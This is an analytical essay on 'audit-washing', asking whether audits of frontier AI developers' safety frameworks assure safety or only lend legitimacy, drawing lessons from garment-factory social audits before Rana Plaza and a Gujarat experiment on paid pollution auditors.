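# Audit-washing: whether audits of AI developers assure safety or only lend legitimacy

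## What an audit promises, and how it can mislead

Audit-washing means using an audit to gain credibility that its scope, independence or evidence does not justify. Critics have applied the term, modelled on "greenwashing", to audits of hiring software and social media companies. They now also apply it to safety audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Supporters of these audits want someone outside the company to check whether its safety promises hold. Critics fear that the audits will become box-ticking and that a clean report will make it easier for a company to build riskier systems.

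### Auditee, auditor and reader

An audit is an examination by a party other than the one responsible for what is examined. The auditor examines the company or site, called the auditee, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others rely on. The report's readers may be shareholders, customers, regulators or neighbours of a factory, and they depend on the auditor because they cannot go in and look. They hope to get assurance, which is justified confidence in a specific claim. A worthless certificate can make them confident without justification.

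In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), published by the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu recount that English law began to require audits in the mid-nineteenth century to protect shareholders from misconduct by directors. Those early auditors had no organised profession, uniform standards or set training. The United States required public companies to publish audited accounts only after the crash of 1929, through the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, and Congress created a body to oversee auditors in 2002, after the scandal at the energy company Enron. Much of the trust that readers now place in company accounts rests on rules that legislators added after something had gone wrong, and AI auditing is far younger than financial auditing.

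An auditor's opinion covers less than the word "audited" suggests, because it applies only to a particular object, period and set of criteria. A financial auditor certifies that a company's statements are accurate, not that the business is any good. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' definition of a software audit, cited by Goodman and Trehu, lists "regulations, standards, guidelines, plans, specifications, and procedures" among the possible criteria. Plans and procedures can be the auditee's own, so a company that sets itself an easy plan and follows it will pass an audit against that plan.

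Sources also disagree about who counts as an outside auditor. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of European AI law, reserves the term "third-party audit" for work by organisations that have no contract with the developer, such as journalists, researchers and regulators. It classes audits by the developer's contractors as second-party audits and links these to the risk of audit-washing, because contractors may cater to their clients. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) instead counts recognised audit firms as external auditors and describes their reports as objective. A company that chooses and pays its auditor (the client-pays model) can therefore advertise the result as an independent external audit, although the first paper would call it a second-party audit. Both papers agree that a company's audit of itself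 is not enough. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because each organisation does them differently and few publish the results.

### Keeping to the steps, and having the right steps

Outsiders most want to see a frontier developer's safety framework checked. This is the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. These capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The company defines a level of capability it considers dangerous, tests new models against that level, and commits to strengthening safeguards or withholding a model that reaches it. It writes the policy, sets the levels, runs the tests and interprets the results, all while racing its competitors to release models. Most of the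 evidence is kept private, so the people who would suffer from the company's mistakes have little to rely on except its word.

An auditor can check whether a company followed the steps it set itself in such a framework (procedural compliance) or whether those steps keep the risk acceptably low (substantive adequacy). Suppose a framework requires specialists to spend forty hours trying to extract weapons instructions from each new model. An auditor can confirm the forty hours by reading the logs and interviewing the specialists, but can't tell from the logs whether forty hours are enough to find what a determined attacker would find in six months. To judge that, the auditor would need its own experts and access, and some view of how much risk is acceptable, and to whom.

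Procedural compliance is still worth checking, because a company that breaks its own rules gives people reason to doubt its other promises. But an opinion on procedural compliance can be entirely correct even when the model is dangerous, and a hurried reader may not notice that the auditor assessed compliance rather than safety.

### Power's rituals of verification

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, raised this worry in general form long before anyone audited an AI company. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (Power 1999, first published in 1997) traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. In Britain, auditing grew alongside the public-sector reforms that began in the 1980s, when accounting methods spread through public services. Power argued that the political demands fit poorly with what audits can do.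 How an audit produces assurance is open to question, and auditing brings its own values into an organisation, often with unintended effects.

In a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) describes how organisations change themselves to be ready for audit. They build control systems and reporting structures so that an inspector has something to inspect. The auditor then examines the system of control, and the record of the work gets more attention than the work itself. Verification becomes a ritual when the visit and the certificate satisfy the public demand for accountability whether or not anyone has learned how well the work is going. Sociologists whom Power draws on explain that organisations put up with this because adopting the practice makes them look legitimate, even if its usefulness is doubtful.

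Sociologists call the result decoupling, the separation of an organisation's formal controls from what it does in practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds. The familiar kind is a gap between policy and practice, where staff ignore the rules. The kind they consider more common and more consequential is a gap between means and ends, where staff follow the rules faithfully but the rules don't achieve their purpose. This happens when it is unclear how the means lead to the ends. They find that trying to monitor such work makes organisations more complex internally, keeps them in perpetual reform and often diverts resources from their core goals.

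An audit of procedural compliance can show whether an organization follows its own policies, but not whether those policies achieve their goals. It may even make the policies less effective if staff focus on the steps an auditor will check. This problem is likely in frontier AI because nobody can yet calculate how much a given test or safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

In an article for The Independent in the 1990s, Power wrote that audits are needed, often very demanding ones, because fraud and waste flourish without strict outside oversight. His complaint was that Britain had let a narrow idea of audit push out other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones. He is more favourable to auditing in the 2019 article, where he argues that once an organisation has to account for a value, that value can gain visibility and practical influence it would otherwise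 lack. For example, a developer that must record every dangerous-capability test for its auditor must at least put somebody in charge of the record. Power also observes that people who know how much their records leave out come to treat them as the facts. Misplaced trust in an audit can therefore begin among the auditee's own staff, before any outsider reads the report.

### What Goodman and Trehu ask of an audit

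Goodman and Trehu (2022) applied the argument to AI, reviewing the laws that were then beginning to require audits in Europe and North America. They welcomed audits but objected that "algorithmic audit" had no settled meaning. Depending on the law, it could be a form that the company filled in about itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. They thought it "fanciful at this stage" to expect such audits to work like established financial ones.

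A bad audit, on their account, can be worse than none, because it creates "a permission structure around poorly designed or implemented AI". If somebody complains that a system does harm, the company can reply that an auditor has examined it. This makes the complaint look like a quarrel with an expert, and gives buyers or officials who might have acted on the complaint an excuse to let the harm continue.

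To guard against this, Goodman and Trehu want every audit scheme to specify in advance who audits, what they audit and when, for what purpose, and by what standard. The "who" includes the auditor's qualifications, independence and access to records. Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, estimated that there were only 10 to 20 reputable firms. The audit should cover more than software, because an auditor who reads only the code will miss what managers told the team to optimise, who can override the system, and how staff concerns reach management. Timing matters because a system that passes in the laboratory may behave differently in use, and developers keep changing it after release.

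They distinguish audits that check whether a system complies with a law or an ethical code from audits that check whether it works as its maker claims. They also list drawbacks that advocates of auditing tend to leave out. A company has little reason to do better than the auditor requires, so the standard can become a ceiling. Staff may avoid looking for problems that would count against them. And by asking whether a tool is fair, an auditor can seem to accept that the tool should exist at all.

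Frontier AI differs most from Goodman and Trehu's examples in the standards available to auditors. They discuss a bill in Washington, DC, under which businesses would audit their own algorithms for discrimination, and allow that self-audit might be enough there because civil rights law already defines the wrong. They expect different results where the harm is less understood or less regulated. No comparable body of law sets an acceptable chance that an AI model will help cause a mass-casualty attack, so the auditor of a safety framework must use the developer's standard or invent one. Goodman and Trehu think it less than ideal for auditors to propose their own standards, and ask that, where no consensus exists, auditors at least state clearly which standard they are applying.

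In March 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on nine algorithms used by government agencies, applying a framework that anyone could download beforehand. Its auditors studied documents, interviewed officials, observed the work and asked what officials did with an algorithm's output. Three algorithms passed and six failed. The auditors had the advantage of working for a state body that was examining other state bodies, and a private company might hand over less. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the view that audits are a ritual that always ends in a pass.

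### Four ways an opinion can fail

An audit can go wrong in four ways, and fixing one may do nothing to fix the others. Critics tend to use the term "audit-washing" for every disappointing audit.

- The opinion is false. An auditor writes that a developer finished its biological-weapons tests before it released a model, when in fact the tests ended a month afterwards. Critics bring a charge of this sort against inspectors who passed garment factories ahead of deadly disasters.
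- The opinion is true but narrow. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer privacy, often makes companies that settle privacy cases hire an outside assessor, who compares the company with its own goals. Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance. During the same period, according to the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle, Google lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.
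- Readers take the opinion for more than the auditor claimed. HireVue, which sells AI for recruitment, advertised its product as having passed a civil rights audit, and critics then disputed both the scope of the audit and the independence of the auditors. Anyone who wanted to compare the advertisement with the audit result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement first.
- The opinion is sound and nobody acts on it. An auditor tells a developer that its safeguards are too weak for its newest model, and the release goes ahead on the planned day with the same safeguards.

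The Google case could belong under the first heading as well as the second, since a court ruling against a company does not settle whether its assessor misreported anything. The distinction matters because a second auditor can expose a false opinion, but will reach the same narrow result if given the same narrow criteria.

Facebook's civil rights audit came close to the last of the four. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company commissioned it in 2018 from Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a partner at Relman Colfax. In their 89-page final report of July 2020, they called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal" and judged its decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump a serious setback. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the proposals but not all. Rashad Robinson,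 who led the campaign group Color of Change, warned that without action by Facebook the recommendations would be "a road map without a vehicle". A year later, disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen revived the same criticisms. Murphy maintained that the audit had produced important and tangible results, so it would be too strong to say that nobody acted. But nothing obliged Facebook to act, which is the weakness Goodman and Trehu stress.

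### The charge as a chain of claims

Applied to frontier developers, the critique makes five linked claims. The developer controls the auditor, the auditor checks what is easy to check, and readers think the result shows more than it does. The credibility the developer gains from the audit then displaces stronger measures, and scaling, the building of ever larger and more capable models, continues at higher risk than it otherwise would. People often assert all five claims together, but each needs its own evidence.

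It is plausible that an auditee controls the audit when it selects the auditor, pays the bill and decides which documents to show. The contract may also give it a redaction right, the power to remove material from the public report. Yet Facebook chose Murphy and Cacace, and they published a damning verdict. If the company's influence showed anywhere, it was in the scope. The audit covered only the United States, while Facebook's conduct in other countries was under heavy criticism. When Facebook later commissioned a human rights assessment for India, rights groups accused its executives of delaying and narrowing it. A test of whether auditees control audits should therefore consider what auditors were free to examine as well as how often they passed the companies they audited. The best evidence on how often they do so comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed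 who paid the auditor.

The claim about easy checks follows from Power's account of organisations that make themselves auditable, and the Dutch auditors are the counterexample. One can test it case by case by comparing what the auditor examined with what could go wrong. One can also test for over-reading by comparing the auditor's wording with the company's announcement and the press coverage. Over-reading does not depend on who controls the auditor, because readers can misread a thorough, independent auditor's report as easily as one from an auditor the company controls.

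Displacement is harder to establish, because an audit can displace a law or a pause in development only if someone was about to impose one. In financial auditing, stricter laws followed both the crash of 1929 and the Enron scandal, which is evidence against displacement. Power complained that audit had crowded out other forms of accountability in Britain, but this was a close observer's judgement rather than a measurement. The realistic alternative to a weak audit may also be no outside review at all.

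The last claim, that an audit can make scaling riskier, is the most alarming and has the least evidence behind it. Goodman and Trehu do not report that Google or Facebook took on a more dangerous project because an assessor had approved the previous one. To show that an audit made scaling riskier, one would have to know what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have trained the same model on the same day, the audit added no danger, even if it added no safety. For the claim to hold, someone who could have stood in the way, such as an investor, a board member, a large customer or a legislator, must have dropped an objection because of the auditor's report.

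## Factory safety audits before the Ali Enterprises fire and the Rana Plaza collapse

Critics of auditing take their worst examples from the garment industry. By 2012, clothing brands had been sending auditors to their suppliers' factories for more than a decade. A fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi that September and the collapse of the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka in April 2013 killed about 1,400 people in total. Auditors had recently reported on Ali Enterprises and on at least two of the factories in Rana Plaza.

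### How a social audit works

A social audit checks how a factory treats its workers, including their safety. It is based on a code of conduct, which a brand imposes on its suppliers by contract and which sets rules on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and fire exits. The brand or the supplier hires an auditing firm, which sends one or more auditors to the site, often for about a day. They look around, go through wage records, question managers and workers, and work down a checklist. The client receives a count of violations, and if the factory has applied for a recognised standard, the firm may issue a certificate. If the auditors find faults, they usually draw up a corrective action plan and may return to see whether the factory has carried it out.

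*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes the checklist of one of the world's largest auditing firms. Its health and safety section had seven yes-or-no items on emergency preparedness (including locked or blocked exits), five on fire safety, eight on toilets and eight on the work floor. None of these four headings covers the building's structural safety.

In that firm's records, the brand nearly always chose which factories to audit and decided whether it or the supplier would pay. Sometimes a factory that wants a certificate commissions and pays for the audit itself, which is the clearest form of the client-pays model. *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime* (LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne, 2017) cites day rates of $500 to $1,500 and an estimate of around $50 billion a year for the whole third-party audit business.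 The client normally keeps the results confidential, so workers usually can't read what the auditors found about their factory's exits.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

Ali Enterprises made clothes in Karachi, chiefly for the German discount retailer KiK. In 2012 it obtained a certificate under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions overseen by Social Accountability International (SAI), a nonprofit in New York. SAI leaves most inspections to affiliated companies. One of these was RINA, a certification company in Genoa, which gave the Karachi inspection to a local subcontractor, RI&CA. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal organisation that has worked with the victims' families, traces this chain in *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*.

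*When Foreign Watchdogs Fail*, Kamal's article for the Pakistani magazine Newsline, cites RINA's own dates for the audit, which ran from 22 June to 5 July 2012, with ten days on site, and for the certificate, which RINA issued on 20 August. RINA later published excerpts from the audit report. The auditors recorded that the factory had enough fire extinguishers, all visible and within reach, that the passages to the exits were clear, and that primary and emergency exits were "kept unlocked while employees are inside facility".

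The factory burned on 11 September, 22 days after RINA issued the certificate. ECCHR counts 260 dead, while *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012), a New York Times investigation, reports at least 262. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the victims.

Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, examined the factory in 2010, 2011 and July 2012 for a European clothing company that was considering buying from it. Each time he found a locked fire exit and minimum wage violations. *Safety Last*, Pakistan Today's reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that when he confronted the owners, they answered that they had SA8000 certification and that it was his business whether he passed or failed them. All three visits came before the factory was certified on 20 August, so the owners may have been claiming a certificate they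 did not yet hold. Either way, they used the claim to dismiss an inspector who was right. The charge that audits add risk depends on whether their reply also satisfied his client, whose order was at stake.

In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, RINA maintains that the factory complied with SA8000 during the audit and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire two months later. This is hard to accept because Shaikh found a locked exit on his last visit, in the same month RINA's audit ended. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign, an alliance of European labour rights groups, that fire extinguishers were put up only on days when auditors came. If so, the auditors may have accurately reported conditions that existed only during their visit.

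Clean Clothes Campaign has also made a graver allegation. Its *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory* states that RINA never went to the factory and that its subcontractor allegedly did not either. This contradicts RINA's account of ten days on site. If the allegation is true, the audit was fabricated and the case shows little about the limits of a careful audit, although it would still reflect badly on the two organisations that accepted the paperwork.

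Partners for Dignity & Rights' *The Karachi Fire* (2012) quotes SAI's broader defence, which was that managers falsify documents and press workers to lie, that even skilled auditors cannot always detect this, and that government inspectors face the same problem. This is a fair point about wage books but a weaker one about fire exits, because an auditor can check whether an exit opens. After the fire, SAI temporarily stopped issuing new certificates in Pakistan and had its certified factories there inspected for fire safety without notice, which suggests that it saw the weakness in arranged visits.

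Auditors at Ali Enterprises could easily check whether the exits were unlocked, and nothing else on their list mattered more, but their finding was either wrong or out of date within days. The case therefore does not fit the complaint that auditors check what is easy rather than what matters.

### Rana Plaza and the defence of scope

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building outside Dhaka that housed five garment factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed at least 1,138 people. A few months earlier, the German company TÜV Rheinland had carried out a social audit of one of the factories, Phantom Apparel, under the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), an auditing scheme for brands and retailers. Bureau Veritas, another inspection company, had audited a second factory in the building and, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fig Leaf for Fashion*, overlooked several obvious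 building violations.

TÜV Rheinland has argued in its defence that a social audit deals with working conditions and is not a structural survey. On its face, the argument is sound. The checklist that Short and colleagues describe contains nothing about columns or load, and nobody would expect an auditor trained to spot faked wage slips to calculate whether a floor can carry generators.

The auditors' narrow brief is a weaker defence in this case because they did comment on the building, describing it as of "good construction quality", according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. Auditors who are not competent to judge a structure should not rate it. ECCHR's *More for show than safety* alleges that TÜV Rheinland also failed to report child labour and discrimination at Phantom Apparel. Both were within the audit's scope, so a narrow brief would not excuse omitting them.

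Readers of these reports had reason to see them as more than a check on working hours. The Daily Star's *Questions over German inspector's certification for Rana Plaza factory* describes third-party social and environmental audits as a prerequisite for producing garments for export. A buyer who asks for one document before placing an order will tend to treat it as general clearance. But one company manager told LeBaron and colleagues that many brands were surprised to learn their clothes were made in Rana Plaza, because their contractors had passed the work on without permission.

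Auditors seem to have done better at Tazreen Fashions in Bangladesh, but they did not prevent the fire that killed more than 100 people there in late 2012. LeBaron and colleagues heard that Underwriters Laboratories had audited the factory for Walmart two months earlier and noted safety concerns. It did not recommend that Walmart withdraw its business or that the plant close.

### What goes with a shorter list of violations

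Disasters show that audits can fail, but not how often or under what conditions. Short and colleagues obtained the records of a large auditing firm, on condition of anonymity, and studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Garments were the largest known category, at 37 per cent of audits. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

Auditors who report more violations may simply have visited worse factories, so the study includes only factories audited at least twice and compares each factory with itself across audits. The firm's managers said they assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, so there is little reason to think they sent particular kinds of auditor to factories that were improving. In these comparisons, several traits of the audit team and the contract were associated with fewer reported violations.

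- When the supplier or its agent paid instead of the brand, auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations, or 5.9 instead of 6.5.
- When someone on the team had audited the same factory before, the count fell by 4 per cent.
- All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female teams, which found about 6 per cent more, and mixed teams, which found about 7 per cent more.
- Less training and less experience also went with shorter lists. Seven extra training courses went with roughly one more violation, and the gain from experience tapered off with the years. A postgraduate degree made no detectable difference.

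Unannounced visits, the remedy that critics most often ask for, yielded only 0.2 more violations on average, a difference that could be chance.

The true number of violations is unknown, so a longer list is only presumed to be a better one. The brands also decided who paid for the audits, so Short and colleagues cannot rule out that something else about those factories explains the gap, whereas the Gujarat experiment changed the payer at random. The effects are also modest, and an 8 per cent difference in the number of violations listed cannot by itself explain how a factory with a locked exit obtains a certificate. The count gives a locked exit and a dirty toilet the same weight, and a factory whose managers had staged the whole visit would appear to be a good one. The study is best read as evidence that familiarity and money affect auditors' judgement, but it does not measure how likely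 auditors are to miss a fatal hazard.

Auditors recorded fewer violations on each further visit, and 2.8 fewer at the fourth audit than at the first. Defenders of social auditing can attribute this decline to factories repairing what auditors find. LeBaron and colleagues collected testimony that supports another explanation, that factories learn what auditors look for.

They surveyed 31 suppliers at the 2012 Canton Fair in China and held 38 interviews in North America and London with auditors and the consumer goods companies that hire them. They also attended two annual conferences of American retailers. Only two interviewees were positive about the audits' ability to raise standards. Suppliers and auditors described double sets of books, purchased emissions data and "shadow factories" that auditors never see. Some suppliers hire former auditors as consultants. When different brands wanted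 the fire extinguisher at different heights, one factory's adviser recommended installing two hooks and moving the extinguisher between them.

The interviews also complicate the claim that the auditee controls the audit, because in supply chains the party with most control is often the brand, which is neither auditor nor auditee. The brand decides how far down the chain auditors go, and most audits stop at the first tier of suppliers, where conditions are likely to be best. Auditors told the researchers that they knew of problems in subcontracted workshops and labour agencies but had no instructions to go there. At the sites they do visit, often after advance notice, auditors usually see the areas that managers choose to show them and speak to the workers who happen to be present that day.

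LeBaron and colleagues picked suppliers that advertised both brand customers and certification, studied one sector, and did not interview the bodies that write the standards. Their figures therefore can't establish how common cheating is, but they do show that the people who buy and sell audits continued to do so despite knowing about the failings.

### Did audits displace unions, inspectors and liability?

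LeBaron and colleagues conclude that the audit regime deflects pressure for stricter state regulation. ECCHR similarly argues that brands can present themselves as good corporate citizens who knew of no problem, which weakens the drive for binding law. This criticism has three parts, concerning unions, public inspection and legal liability, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Audits could plausibly have taken the place of unions, but this effect has not been measured. Workers are in the factory every day and know which doors are locked, and they could refuse to work behind them if they had a union to protect them. A private auditor cannot protect a worker who speaks out. Auditors also do a poor job of assessing the right to organise. Short and colleagues had to leave it out of their count because, according to their interviewees, auditors applied it only in certain factories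 or interpreted it differently from country to country. An audit report can therefore look thorough but contain little useful information about workers' right to organise, which might have made audits less necessary. This does not establish that workers in audited factories would otherwise have had strong unions.

The effect on public inspection is better documented. Private auditors usually cannot fine or prosecute, and LeBaron and colleagues point out that they cannot even require an owner to unlock a door. State inspectors have such powers in many countries, and the public can often read their findings. The clearest example of audits substituting for regulation comes from Britain. While the Modern Slavery Act of 2015 was being drafted, a coalition of companies and charities stopped pushing for stricter law and backed a clause under which companies disclose their voluntary efforts, including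 audits, which lawmakers could then cite.

Yet the state was often absent before the auditors arrived. SAI could fairly argue that without its certificate, a factory in Karachi would not have had a diligent government inspector instead. The Bangladeshi government's record after Rana Plaza supports that argument. The Financial Express' *Inspection authority fails to eliminate safety hazards in garment factories* (2019) reported, from a study of the official figures, that factories the government oversaw had completed 36 per cent of their structural repairs, 37 per cent of electrical repairs and 31 per cent of fire safety repairs. Many of these factories lacked the big Western buyers who could have pressed for repairs, so the figures are not quite fair to the inspectors. Still, it is difficult to argue that social audits crowded out an inspectorate that did so little where it worked alone.

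The critics' strongest evidence concerns liability. RINA's certificate benefited Ali Enterprises but did not protect its workers, and RINA paid them nothing through any of the proceedings that the complainants describe. In September 2015 lawyers for 180 families asked for mediation, and RINA rejected compensation. Prosecutors in Turin opened a criminal investigation, which moved to Genoa in 2016. In 2018 Pakistani and European organisations complained about RINA to the Italian National Contact Point, a government office that hears complaints against multinationals under OECD guidelines. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that after months of talks RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have brought payments to the families and obliged it to improve its auditing. The office issued its final statement in December 2020. ECCHR observes that certificates create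 a lot of trust at almost no legal risk.

LeBaron and colleagues acknowledge that other research, by industry, charities and some scholars, finds that audits bring limited improvements in some sectors. Many of their interviewees agreed that audits bring partial gains early on, before progress stalls. Social auditing may therefore have made ordinary factories slightly better while doing little to prevent the rare disasters that kill hundreds of people.

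### The Bangladesh Accord

Within weeks of the collapse, clothing companies and trade unions agreed to the legally binding Bangladesh Accord of 2013, which initially included 222 companies. It still relied on inspections, as earlier audit schemes had, but it added obligations around them. Independent inspectors examined fire, electrical and structural safety, which the Rana Plaza audits had left out or passed over. Each factory's inspection report and repair plan were public. Factories had to make the repairs, and brands had to stop buying from those that did not. Workers gained training and a channel for complaints.

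Accord factories made early progress on unsafe exits, the hazard that had killed people at Ali Enterprises. Anner's *Binding Power* (2018) reports that 97 per cent of the factories lacked safe exits in 2013 because of lockable or collapsible gates, and that 96.5 per cent of factories had dealt with the problem by March 2018. The number of covered factories in multi-purpose buildings like Rana Plaza fell from 155 to 79 between 2014 and 2018.

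The scheme, now called the Bangladesh Safety Agreement, covers 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers and has the support of 248 brands. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* reports 76,804 inspections and an average repair rate of 81 per cent at 30 September 2026. A local body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, now does the inspections. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), with data to 30 June, breaks the average down by hazard and shows that the most expensive repairs are further behind than the average suggests.

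| Hazard | Findings | Inspectors have verified the repair | Verified, or ready for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits and escape routes | 25,559 | 75% | 89% |
| Fire alarms and detection | 3,324 | 55% | 66% |
| Fire suppression | 2,896 | 52% | 63% |
| Structural strengthening | 12,428 | 74% | 79% |
| Boilers | 23,871 | 13% | 73% |

Thirteen years after Rana Plaza, about a quarter of the structural strengthening and nearly half of the work on fire alarms still lack an inspector's approval. Part of this backlog exists because inspectors keep finding new faults. The low verified share for boilers is also less alarming than it looks, because regular follow-up inspections began only in June 2025 and the share had nearly doubled from the 7 per cent that the RMG Sustainability Council gave for the end of March.

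The last two columns let the public compare the boiler repairs that factories report with the much smaller share that somebody has checked. A conventional social audit might have ended with the factory's report. The council also publishes what happened to the 641 boilers with critical defects. Inspectors had confirmed the repair of 51 per cent, and the rest were out of use, 36 per cent temporarily and 13 per cent permanently. At Tazreen, by contrast, production continued after auditors had noted the danger.

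The Accord's record does not show which of its features made it effective. A rival programme led by companies such as Gap, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, lacked the Accord's binding contract with unions but claimed a repair rate of 93 per cent when it closed, as Just Style reported. The Alliance reported its own results and chose how to count them, but the figure suggests that money, engineers and a frightened industry could achieve a good deal without such a contract. Both programmes started after a disaster that had shamed their members, and no comparable group of factories had ordinary audits under the same pressure.

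New York University's business school, NYU Stern (2017), reported that only 79 factories in the two programmes together had passed a final inspection after four years. Researchers at NYU later put the number of subcontracting factories outside the main programmes at perhaps 3,000, so the Accord, like the social audits, largely missed factories below the first tier. Enforcement also became less certain when the Accord had to leave Bangladesh and hand its inspections to the council. The Daily Star reported that the council, unlike the original agreement, could not legally force brands to drop factories that made no progress. *Industrial Safety in the RMG Sector in the Post Accord Alliance Era* (2021), from the Centre for Policy Dialogue, a research institute in Dhaka, describes a rise in industrial accidents after the main period of Accord and Alliance work ended in 2018, and finds the rise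 difficult to explain after so much repair.

The Accord is also evidence against the strongest version of the claim that audits displace binding rules, because brands that had relied on social audits for years accepted binding duties once the audits had publicly failed. At first they did so only in Bangladesh, where the shock was greatest. The Karachi fire came seven months before Rana Plaza, but the agreement took more than ten years to reach Pakistan, as Clean Clothes Campaign complained in *Solidarity with survivors and a call on brands* on the fire's thirteenth anniversary in 2025. It added that most brands still managed their supply chains mainly through social audits.

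## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

The factory records could not show whether the payer influences the auditor, because the brands had decided who paid. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this problem through random assignment. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year study, run with the state's environmental regulator, which changed how auditors of polluting plants were chosen and paid. Pollution also suits such a test because a second person can repeat a reading at the same pipe.

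### Readings just under the limit

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought the board's inspections were failing, set up a scheme requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and the chimney gases, and sent its report to both the plant and the board.

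The safeguards were strict on paper. Every team needed four members with relevant degrees, had to renew its certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

Regulators, auditors and plants told the researchers that the scheme produced unreliable information. A plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants reported an average price of about 24,000. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The board's officials mostly reviewed the reports as a formality. Manufacturers went to court to have the scheme abolished because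 the board did nothing with the reports. A teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016) reports that the High Court ruled against them in 2010 and told the board to ensure that audit data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

To measure how wrong the reports were, the researchers sent independent technical staff to repeat the auditors' measurements without notice. The two sets of readings differed clearly for suspended particulate matter, the dust and droplets in boiler smoke, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants under the ordinary rules, auditors reported 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the independent staff found 19 per cent in that range. Auditors reported 7 per cent of readings above the limit, and the independent staff found 59 per cent.

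The repeat measurements did not bunch just below the limit. They would have if plants had spent just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet, so neither explains the bunching in the auditors' readings. Auditors also failed to record some very low readings, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit cost less than documenting a clean chimney. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

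### Four changes to the rules

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. Most were textile factories. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant from the certified firms that had volunteered, and the plant had to use that auditor.
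- **Pooled payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, whatever they reported. This was nearly double the usual price and covered the average cost of an audit with a small margin.
- **Repeat measurement.** Staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where, and in the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy.
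- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, a fall of about 80 per cent. But they still placed 39 per cent of readings for suspended particulate matter in the band just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the independent staff's readings.

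The improvement came from changing the terms of the auditors' work, not from recruiting more honest firms. Of the 34 audit firms active in 2010, 15 worked under both sets of rules at once, as nine had the year before. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old. A scheme that only selects reputable auditors would have missed the cause of the improvement.

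About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that plants in the treated group also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollution hardly differed. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of how badly effluent depletes the oxygen in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose effluent received no further treatment, almost seven times the legal limit of 30.

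A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11, although the researchers argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Plants far above the limit had cut their pollution without getting below it.

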